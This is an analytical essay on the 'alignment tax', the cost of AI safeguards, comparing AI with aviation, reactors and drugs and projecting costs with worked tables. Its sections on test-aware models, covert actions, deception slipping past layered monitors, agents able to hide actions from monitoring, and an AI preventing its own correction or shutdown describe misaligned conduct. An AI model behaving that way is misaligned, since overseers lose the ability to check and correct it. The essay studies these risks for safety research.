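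None of these examples includes a comparison of the same work's cost before and after AI took it over. Cheaper testing can also raise total spending on safety, as with software bugs. The agents' findings led OpenAI to patch software, tighten its network and notify the suppliers of the affected programs.

In October, two outside organizations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, also reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

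## Whether AI resembles the industries where safety became cheap

The argument that the alignment tax will fall because safeguards became cheaper in older industries is an analogy, and it works only if AI shares the features that made safety cheaper there. Aircraft and language models are both complicated products that can do serious harm, but nobody can forecast a cost from that resemblance.

Five conditions accompanied the falling costs:

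- The hazard stayed the same while engineers learned about it. Fuel vapour ignites under much the same conditions in every airliner.
- Engineers could improve the safeguard without redesigning the product. A scrubber cleans a power plant's exhaust and leaves the boiler alone.
- Companies made or used the same thing many times, like the jet engines that ran for hundreds of thousands of hours.
- People survived the failures and studied them. After an air crash there are still investigators, and other aircraft to repair.
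- The rules applied to every competitor, so a company that paid for safety didn't lose customers to one that refused.

The cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. American reactors posed a stable hazard and a single regulator oversaw every builder, yet reactors became far more expensive, so those two conditions are not enough to make safety cheap.

### Four readings of the precedents

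Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect ordinary safety engineering to carry over to AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists methods that AI developers can borrow. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a threshold, and access controls give it only the permissions its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will adopt such methods mainly for commercial reasons, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

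But they don't predict that control will be cheap. They expect a growing percentage of human jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers came to monitor machines. Safety engineering could therefore succeed while the safety share rises. It can also lead to a decision not to use AI at all, in which case the cost of safety is whatever the AI would have contributed. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), Nancy Leveson, a leading figure in safety engineering, argued for keeping "unassurable technologies like AI" out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

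Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the opposite lesson from engineering history in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their subject is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. *Resources for Chapter 10*, a companion page to the book, defines the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe". They give the examples of space probes, which engineers can't reach after launch, and computer security, where it is hard to defend against someone who searches for rare weaknesses.

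In their other example, the nuclear reactor, the reaction amplifies itself and the margin of safety is narrow. In a uranium reactor, about 0.65% of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction emerge late, some by many seconds. If each generation of neutrons is 0.1% larger than the last, the reaction needs these late neutrons to grow, and power takes tens of seconds to double. If each is 0.7% larger, the reaction can grow without them, and power in a typical water-cooled reactor can multiply many times within a second. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would combine these difficulties with those of probes and computer security.

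Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The graphs sketch his impressions and don't plot data. He wants researchers to find ways of turning more compute into better alignment. If they succeed, spending on alignment may well rise along with spending on everything else.

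Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has tried to estimate the gap. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. Some AI companies publicly put the risk of human extinction at 10–20%, and some engineers told him 60–70%. He concluded that the AI industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

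That factor doesn't follow from the reported figures, since even certain extinction would be only 10 million times a limit of one in 10 million. The limit is also annual, while the estimates seem to be totals. Spread over 20 years, a 10% risk is about 0.5% a year, or some 50,000 times the limit, and a 65% risk is about 500,000 times the limit. These estimates are opinions, not measured failure rates, but even a total risk of 0.1% over the same period would be 500 times the limit.

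Airlines reduced the risk of death per boarding about 39-fold in roughly half a century. At that pace, a 50,000-fold improvement would take about 140 years. But a large improvement need not be slow or expensive. If three safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions and fail independently, together they miss one in a million.

### How far AI meets the conditions

AI's hazards aren't stable, because more capable models can do harm in new ways. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman. The Ukrainian news report *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* ("Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible", InternetUA, 2026) describes Russell's similar objection to treating alignment as a one-off process after which people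 can leave a system to run by itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the dangers lie outside the model and are already familiar. Email filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they add that automated tools for finding software flaws surpassed unaided experts years ago. The tools were free to everyone, including attackers, and defenders came to rely on them. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that teenagers could once bring down major websites.

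Strengthening the rest of society would also change who pays for safety. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it does not impose costs on AI companies. Schools, hospitals and power companies would have to pay for better defences, or governments would pay for them. The alignment tax could then look small while society's total spending on safety grew.

AI partly meets the condition that safeguards be separable. Developers can replace a classifier without changing the model it monitors, whereas safety training alters the model itself and has sometimes damaged its reasoning. Russell doubts that developers can add safety afterwards to models trained on vast amounts of text, a method he calls "intrinsically unsafe". Narayanan and Kapoor think the most useful safeguards against misuse must be separate from the model anyway. A model can't distinguish a marketer from a criminal when it writes a persuasive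 email, but an email filter can check the sender, the links and other messages. Their argument is convincing for misuse but less so for a model that pursues harmful goals of its own, because that model could also try to evade the filter.

AI has many repeated units if we count queries, but only a few if we count generations of models. The reactor data are a reason for caution, because experience lowered costs only when the same firm built the same design again.

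So far, people have survived AI failures, and outside investigators have examined some of them, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Airlines learned from engine shutdowns partly because the regulator examined the cause of each one, but AI developers don't have to report every failure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the EU's reporting requirement and cites two incidents from May and June 2026 that became known only later.

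Competition is a harder problem. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such races are an old problem with a known solution. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. In self-driving cars, Waymo had both the best safety record and the most commercial success, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes. But four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, and a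 crash is relatively easy to trace to a particular car. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation systems cause and regulators have been slow to act.

Rules for AI may also be hard to enforce. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is difficult to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are well known. They estimate that models anyone can download are only a few months behind the best ones. A strict rule on the leading companies might therefore protect the public only briefly but put those companies at a lasting disadvantage.

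### A system that behaves well only when tested

Engineers normally treat tests as a sample of how a product will behave in use. To show with 95% confidence that a product fails less than once in a million uses, they need about three million trials without a failure, because a product that failed once in a million uses would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. No carmaker could afford three million crash tests, but three million AI conversations at one cent each would cost $30,000. But if a model can recognize a test and behaves differently in real use, the trials are no evidence of safety, however many are run.

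Cars offer a partial precedent for AI models that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software turned the pollution controls fully on only when it recognized an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. The cars could not learn to recognize the researchers' equipment, but a model that is good at spotting tests might also spot an imitation of ordinary use.

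Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when there are signs of a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions such as hiding information from users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often included the possibility that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

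Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They say AI also makes deception easier to detect, and that developers have an advantage because they can look inside the model. They also expect organizations to trust AI gradually. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job.

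Giving an AI system more responsibility only as it does well in minor jobs protects against a system that makes the same kind of mistake everywhere. It does little against a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, because its early record would look excellent. Looking inside the model could help if researchers can tell harmful plans from harmless ones.

Deception would also make it harder to combine cheap safeguards. Three safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous cases would together miss one in a million if they failed independently. If a deceptive model got past all three in one dangerous case in 1,000, the combined failure rate would be at least one in 1,000. Twin-engine airliners had the same weakness, since one fuel shortage could stop both engines.

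Barak thinks perhaps the most important good news in AI safety is that models have not shown very significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. He warns that if models started scheming, their awareness of their situation would make it hard even to measure alignment. Developers would then struggle to tell whether a cheaper safeguard protected people as well as the one it replaced, and every claim that the alignment tax is falling depends on that comparison.

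### A failure that nobody can repair

Yudkowsky develops the comparison with space probes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio, so engineers could correct problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Remote updates were valuable, but they couldn't repair an error that cut off contact. An AI that prevented people from changing it or switching it off would create the same problem.

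Many alignment researchers emphasize how much they can learn before then. Paul Christiano, quoted in the discussion under *Irretrievability*, expects experiments and trial and error to provide "a lot of feedback about what works". The researcher Sam Marks, also quoted there, suggests that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve.

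Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people learn from smaller failures. He says a company gets many attempts at designing a good shoe, but its founders get only one attempt at making that company succeed. The disagreement is about whether developers will learn enough. One participant in the discussion points out that his historical examples can't settle this, because they give no way to measure how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. Having only one attempt makes failure worse but not certain. Another participant notes that Germany had only one attempt when it invaded France in 1940, and succeeded.

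Learning from accidents is much riskier when some of them could be unrecoverable. Suppose each serious accident has a 10% chance of being unrecoverable. The chance of getting through five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance of getting through ten is 35%. Aviation improved through far more than ten serious accidents, none of which could have ended flying itself. If AI developers can't safely learn that way, they have to pay in advance for protection they may turn out not to need.

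An industry can know about a hazard in advance and still not pay to fix it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post claims that at least two people in the Soviet nuclear industry had worked out, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode. According to the commenter, officials considered the technical fix too expensive and relied on written instructions instead, although the control panel didn't display the value operators needed to follow them. This is weak evidence, since the commenter names no documents. But safety officials also rejected fuel-tank inerting twice because of its cost.

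An industry that learns from its failures can lose many lives and a great deal of money, even when the failures are survivable. Gilman reports that the unnamed head of an AI company told Russell that governments would not act until after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that he regarded this as the best case. Russell estimates that Chernobyl killed around 4,000 people and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's money. A developer's accounts would not list any of these losses as the cost of a safeguard.

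### Experience that may not transfer

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough, argues that progress has been smooth and that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, so developers can fail many times and correct their mistakes. Leike likewise expects safeguards to develop "incrementally with our models". But even gradual progress can reach a point where existing methods stop working. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that many methods will start to fail once models are far beyond human ability.

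On a learning curve, cost can level off if only some experience carries over from one generation of models to the next. Suppose developers make the same number of units with every generation, and half of all their experience becomes useless when a new one arrives. If one generation's output counts as 1, their useful experience is 1 after the first generation, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third, and it never exceeds 2. If each doubling of experience cuts cost by 20%, cost can never fall more than 20% below its level at the end of the first generation. It would keep falling if all experience carried over.

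Rapid growth, however, can keep making a safeguard cheaper even though each model is new. If each generation answers ten times as many queries as the last, useful experience grows about tenfold each time, even if half of it is lost. But growth doesn't protect people from the first copies of a new model, which start work before anyone has experience with that model.

Some problems also take time to discover, however many copies are tested at once. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidizer vapour that had leaked into the feed lines during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Testing a thousand probes for one month would have accumulated far more operating time than that flight without revealing the problem. An AI model that changes after months of continuous work could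 similarly pass many short tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI for important tasks slowly, which would leave time to learn. As of 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in such tasks. But *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that a technology can have gradual effects and still differ fundamentally from earlier ones. Slow adoption by customers also doesn't slow the company that builds the models, which can use a new model in its own research immediately.

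### Where AI is better placed

AI developers can add a safeguard to every copy of a model they run, within hours and at almost no cost. By contrast, mechanics had to add inerting to existing airliners one by one. But developers can't update models that people have downloaded, and an update can itself cause a failure, which is how Viking 1 was lost.

AI researchers can also create failures deliberately and cheaply. They train a model, called a model organism, to misbehave in a particular way, then test ways of detecting or correcting the misbehavior. This resembles crash testing, except that researchers can restore the model and repeat the test thousands of times. But a model deliberately trained to misbehave may differ from one that came to misbehave during ordinary training.

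AI can take over more of the alignment research, whereas nuclear reactors couldn't help their designers make them safe. Greenblatt says that basic methods for using AI to help people supervise stronger systems have worked better than he expected. Barak also expects AI to help, but says it won't be a "magic bullet", because alignment needs repeated experiments and companies will keep giving AI increasingly important tasks in the meantime. The advantage depends on people being able to check the AI's work, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for a claim that a model has good intentions.

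### Drug development and the choice of precedents

Both sides choose examples that support their views. Narayanan and Kapoor's steamboats and mines are cases in which regulation eventually worked. Yudkowsky's probes are ones that NASA lost, although Viking 1 operated on Mars for six years before contact ended. Aircraft, reactors and software are a better mix because they include both rising and falling costs. But they are familiar industries with good records rather than a random sample of the industries that have had to pay for safety.

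Medicine is an obvious omission. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell says developers should have to show that an AI system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. He also told Gilman that the White House had begun discussing with AI companies a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the US.

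The cost of developing medicines has risen for most of the past 75 years. In 2012 drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University estimated the average cost of developing an approved drug, in 2013 dollars, at about $1.0 billion for drugs first tested on people in 1983–94 and $2.6 billion for those first tested in 1995–2007. Other researchers have estimated lower costs, partly because they used different samples of companies.

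The whole product became more expensive even though many of the tools used to develop it became much cheaper. Chemists learned to make and screen compounds far faster, and the cost of reading DNA fell steeply.

Safety explains only part of this. Scannell and his colleagues thought regulators had become more cautious after each disaster and seldom relaxed a requirement. But new drugs also had to improve on a growing stock of effective older ones, and companies had spent freely on research that produced little. The large trials required for approval test whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe, so nobody can cleanly separate the two costs. Almost half of the $2.6 billion is the cost of tying up money for years before a drug earns anything.

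Failed products make up much of the rest. Only about 12% of drugs tested on people win approval, so revenue from each approved drug has to cover roughly eight attempts. AI developers may face a similar cost. InternetUA reports that concerns about alignment led OpenAI not to release a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra. If such decisions become common, the alignment tax will have to include the cost of unreleased models, which measurements of a safeguard's overhead leave out.

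Drugs resemble AI in a way that cars don't, because each new drug can harm people through a mechanism that no earlier drug had. A company therefore has to run a new series of trials for each drug, and AI developers may have to do the same for each new generation of models. But drug trials are slow because illnesses and side effects take time to develop, and expensive because doctors have to recruit patients and follow them for years. AI developers can run many of their tests at once on copies of the same model. They would lose much of that advantage if the most important failures appeared only after months of use, or only when the model assigned a very low probability to being tested.

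The number of drugs approved per dollar spent stopped falling around 2010 and then recovered somewhat, partly because better knowledge of genetics helped companies choose which drugs to develop.

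## Projecting the alignment tax: a worked calculation

Cotton-Barratt represents the future tax as a curve, which he calls a safety tax function. For each level of capability a technology might reach, the curve shows how much developers must spend on safety to avert the danger, as a percentage of their spending on capability. Their actual spending on safety may be lower.

How the alignment tax changes over time depends on whether a problem can be solved once or needs continuing work. Suppose a problem that can be solved once takes $1 billion to solve. If developers have spent $10 billion on capability by then, the tax is 10%, and by the time they have spent $100 billion, it is 1%. With an ongoing problem such as computer security, spending on safety has to keep growing. If it grows in step with spending on capability, a tax that starts at 10% stays there, and if it grows faster, the tax rises.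 Many problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they still add a little to the cost of sending every message.

Cotton-Barratt expects most curves to peak in the middle. A technology needs little protection while it is weak. As it becomes more powerful, developers have to pay for safeguards and for the research to invent them. Once the technology is mature and researchers have nothing important left to discover, only the cost of the safeguards remains, and the tax settles at a long-run level. A curve could also have several peaks, or never rise above its long-run level if researchers finish the safety work early.

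In a follow-up, he argues that the alignment tax will probably peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He also thinks the tax curve for AI is unusually changeable, because advances in AI can alter how much safety costs. His claim about the peak is a judgement, since nobody has measured the tax on such systems.

### The calculation

A simpler calculation shows how the tax on today's kind of safeguard might change with experience:

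T(n) = T(0) × [(1 - l)(1 + g)/(1 - p)]^n

T(0) is the initial tax, and n is the number of times cumulative use doubles. With each doubling, learning cuts the cost of a given safeguard by l, rising stringency adds g to the total safety cost, and the cost of the AI without safeguards falls by p.

All the inputs are illustrative. The tax starts at 20%, the same as OpenAI's estimate for its monitoring system alone. The AI costs $100, so its safeguards initially cost $20. Cumulative use doubles ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. I use learning rates of 7% and 13% because the rates for scrubbers, catalytic systems and repeated nuclear reactors fall within this range.

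With a learning rate of 7%, each doubling multiplies the cost of the safeguards by 0.93. Ten doublings multiply it by 0.93¹⁰, or 0.484, which reduces the cost to $9.68 and the tax to 9.7%. With a learning rate of 13%, the multiplier is 0.87¹⁰, or 0.248, and the tax falls to 5.0%.

Suppose that stringency adds 10% to the bill with each doubling. In the 7% case, the bill then grows by a factor of 0.93 × 1.10 = 1.023 per doubling and reaches $25 after ten doublings. The bill would stay constant if stringency added 1/0.93 - 1, or 7.5%, per doubling. At that rate, developers could roughly double protection over ten doublings without raising the tax.

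Finally, keep stringency fixed but let the AI get 20% cheaper with each doubling. Its cost falls from $100 to $10.74, while the safeguards still cost $9.68, so the tax is 90%. The results for both learning rates are:

| Other changes with each doubling | Tax at a 7% learning rate | Tax at a 13% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| Stringency adds 10% to the bill | 25% | 13% |
| The AI gets 20% cheaper | 90% | 46% |
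| Both | 234% | 120% |

Customers may not feel burdened by a 90% tax, because they now pay about $20 for something that used to cost $120. But a competitor that leaves out the safeguards can undercut the safe product by 47%, up from 17% at the start.

The results are proportional to the starting value, so a tax that began at 1% would end at one twentieth of each figure in the table. Errors in a rate compound, so if the true learning rate is 8% instead of 7%, the final tax is about a tenth lower, and each further percentage point has a similar effect. Forecasts from past cost trends have typically been wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years, which is small compared with the gap between 9.7% and 90%. The tax also falls less if developers learn from generations of models instead of from queries. In that case, a 7% learning rate brings it down only to 16% by the eighth generation.

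### Safeguards that use chips and safeguards that use people

The 90% result applies only if whatever makes the AI cheaper doesn't also make the safeguards cheaper. A classifier runs on the same chips as the model it protects, so if chips halve in price, both costs halve and the tax stays the same.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of AI performance by a factor of about three each year, on top of the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A classifier benefits from better algorithms only if its developers improve it too, as Anthropic did when it switched to a newer classifier and faster software. Competition can reduce an AI company's profit margin without making any safeguard cheaper to run, so the alignment tax can rise relative to the price customers pay.

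Cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of human review. Suppose a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on each task, so each review costs 50 cents. Reviewing 1% of tasks then adds half a cent to the average task. If the AI costs 5 cents per task, the tax is 10%. If the AI's cost then falls to half a cent, the tax rises to 100%. To get back to 10%, the company would have to review only one task in 1,000, and would need a much better way to choose which one.

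Even a small amount of human work can keep the tax from falling much. Suppose that $2 of the original $20 in the main calculation pays for people and the other $18 pays for computing, which gets cheaper along with the AI. Learning reduces the amount of each that is needed by 7% per doubling. After ten doublings, the tax is 17.7%, only slightly lower than at the start, and people account for just over half of the safety cost. If people had accounted for half of the original cost, the tax would be 50% after ten doublings.

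An outside audit doesn't get cheaper when chips do, but one audit may cover a model for as long as it is in service. The audit's cost per task then halves each time the model's total use doubles. Audits would become a heavy burden mainly if a company released many models with few users each, or if every update needed a new audit.

### How long ten doublings would take

Google's figures give a rough idea of how fast AI use is growing. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in 2024, about 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion in 2026. Google also reports how many tokens pass through its APIs, the interfaces that let other software use its models. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gives 7 billion a minute, and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives about 22 billion. O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects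 internal search integration*, cites a post by Google's chief executive in October 2026 that puts the number at nearly 32 billion. These figures imply:

| Measure | Growth in a year | Time per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Google services, 2024–25 | 49-fold | 2.1 months | 1.8 years |
| All Google services, 2025–26 | 6.7-fold | 4.4 months | 3.7 years |
| Google's APIs, October 2025–October 2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months | 4.6 years |

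The table shows growth in the rate of use, while the learning curve depends on cumulative use. The two double equally fast as long as growth is steady. With the rate doubling every 5.5 months, cumulative use so far equals about eight months of use at the current rate. If the rate stopped growing now, cumulative use would take almost 700 years to double ten more times.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of experience. A reasoning model may use many more tokens than an older model for the same task, which doesn't necessarily teach anyone more about its safeguards. O'Shei argues that much of the API traffic comes from Google's own Search and office software, but Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* attributes an earlier figure in the series, 10 billion tokens a minute, to direct use by customers. These numbers are all from one company, and other developers may have grown faster or slower.

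### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The assumption that AI gets 20% cheaper per doubling is close to one recent estimate. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability measure based on benchmark scores. It found that the price per token of a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, which is 21% per doubling if a doubling takes 5.5 months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, which are falls of about 25% and 18% per doubling.

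Zhu's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59% a year, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Some benchmark questions may also have leaked into newer models' training data, which would make those models look more capable than they are. Leaving out six suspect benchmarks made the estimated fall much slower under two of Zhu's three statistical methods.

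Studies that follow the cheapest way to reach a given score find much faster declines. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the tokens each model used on three benchmarks by the lowest price available at the time. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5–10 a year. Epoch AI, an AI research organization, had earlier found a factor of 9 to 900, depending on the milestone, but warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

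These estimates lead to very different projections for safeguards that don't share in the fall. The table uses a 7% learning rate, fixed stringency and 5.5 months per doubling:

| Fall in the price of AI | Fall per doubling | Tax after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year (low end of Zhu's interval) | 5% | 16% |
| 40% a year (Zhu's main estimate) | 21% | 99% |
| 59% a year (high end of Zhu's interval) | 33% | 560% |
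| Fivefold a year (low end for Gundlach and colleagues) | 52% | 14,900% |

In the last row, the safeguards cost 149 times as much as the AI. A company facing that ratio would automate the human work, do less of it, or stop offering the product.

All four rows assume that customers keep using AI of the same capability as it gets cheaper, but many upgrade instead. Zhu found that new models usually enter the market at about the price of the models they surpass, so a customer who always upgrades pays roughly the same per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the leading models on their benchmarks became 3–18 times as expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. At the low end of that range, a safeguard with a fixed cost would fall from 20% of the cost of the AI to less than 7% in a year, without any learning.

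The fixed cost in that example is doubtful, since a more capable model may need more protection. Developers also decide how much to spend on protection, and the price of computing can affect that decision. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models companies that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the companies are identical, cheaper computing makes them safer only if spending more on both raises safety faster than performance. If each gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve, cheaper computing makes them less safe. In that case, a low tax could mean that companies had spent too little on protection. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish which case applies to AI.

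### Peak and average tax

Even if the average tax is low, a company may spend too little on safety when the danger is greatest. Suppose making AI safe requires a 5% tax for nine years and a 100% tax for one, an average of 14.5%. A company that budgets 14.5% every year will spend almost three times what it needs in the nine safer years and about a seventh of what it needs in the dangerous one. Research funded in the safer years could reduce the tax needed in the dangerous year, but running a classifier in those years would not protect anyone later.

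Cotton-Barratt thinks that whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax depends most on how high it peaks and then, in order, on how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts, and the long-run level of the tax. He thinks coordination would be fairly easy if the tax never exceeded 0.1%, but would take a very serious effort if safety at some point required 1,000 times as much spending as capability.

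Competition makes a high peak in the alignment tax harder to pay for. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the economic model, companies tend to spend less on safety when they are evenly matched. Safety can be especially poor when one company has a small lead, because its rivals may give up safety to catch up.

Developers can also respond to a peak by slowing work on capability until safety catches up. Cotton-Barratt suggests that after a sudden jump in capability, almost all additional work may need to go into safety for a while. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for creating the option to slow down before anyone knows whether it will be needed, particularly as AI approaches the power to transform society. If developers did slow down, the tax would consist mostly of delay, which a projection based on the cost per query would leave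 out.

The tax can also be concentrated within a single system, as with Gooen's safeguard, which makes rare, dangerous actions cost 100 times as much. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, he gives developing and deploying advanced AI as examples of critical tasks, and suggests that governments might restrict some decisions to specially approved AI agents. If AI becomes capable enough that 10% of its actions need this safeguard, the whole system will cost almost 11 times as much as without it.

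### Measurements that would improve the projection

AI companies could gather most of the missing data from their own accounts and records. The most useful measurements would be:

- **The total safety bill for one AI system**, divided into computing, human work that grows with use, and one-off costs. Without this division, nobody can tell how much of the bill will fall along with the price of AI.
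- **The cost of a fixed level of protection at several dates.** Researchers would need to test each version against the same attacks, and count the harmless requests it refuses, to make sure that a cheaper safeguard is just as good.
- **A record of every safeguard that developers add or remove**, with its cost and the reason for the change. This would show how fast stringency is growing.
- **The cost of completing the same tasks without safeguards.** Posted prices leave out private discounts, and prices per token don't show how many tokens a task needs. Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had fallen for a given level of quality.
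- **The cumulative use of each safeguard**, counted in tasks as well as tokens, and how much of its design carries over to the next model.
- **The tax on the most dangerous actions**, and the share of all actions that need the strictest safeguards. Repeating this for each new model would give early warning of a peak.
- **The time lost to safety work**, including paused training and postponed releases.
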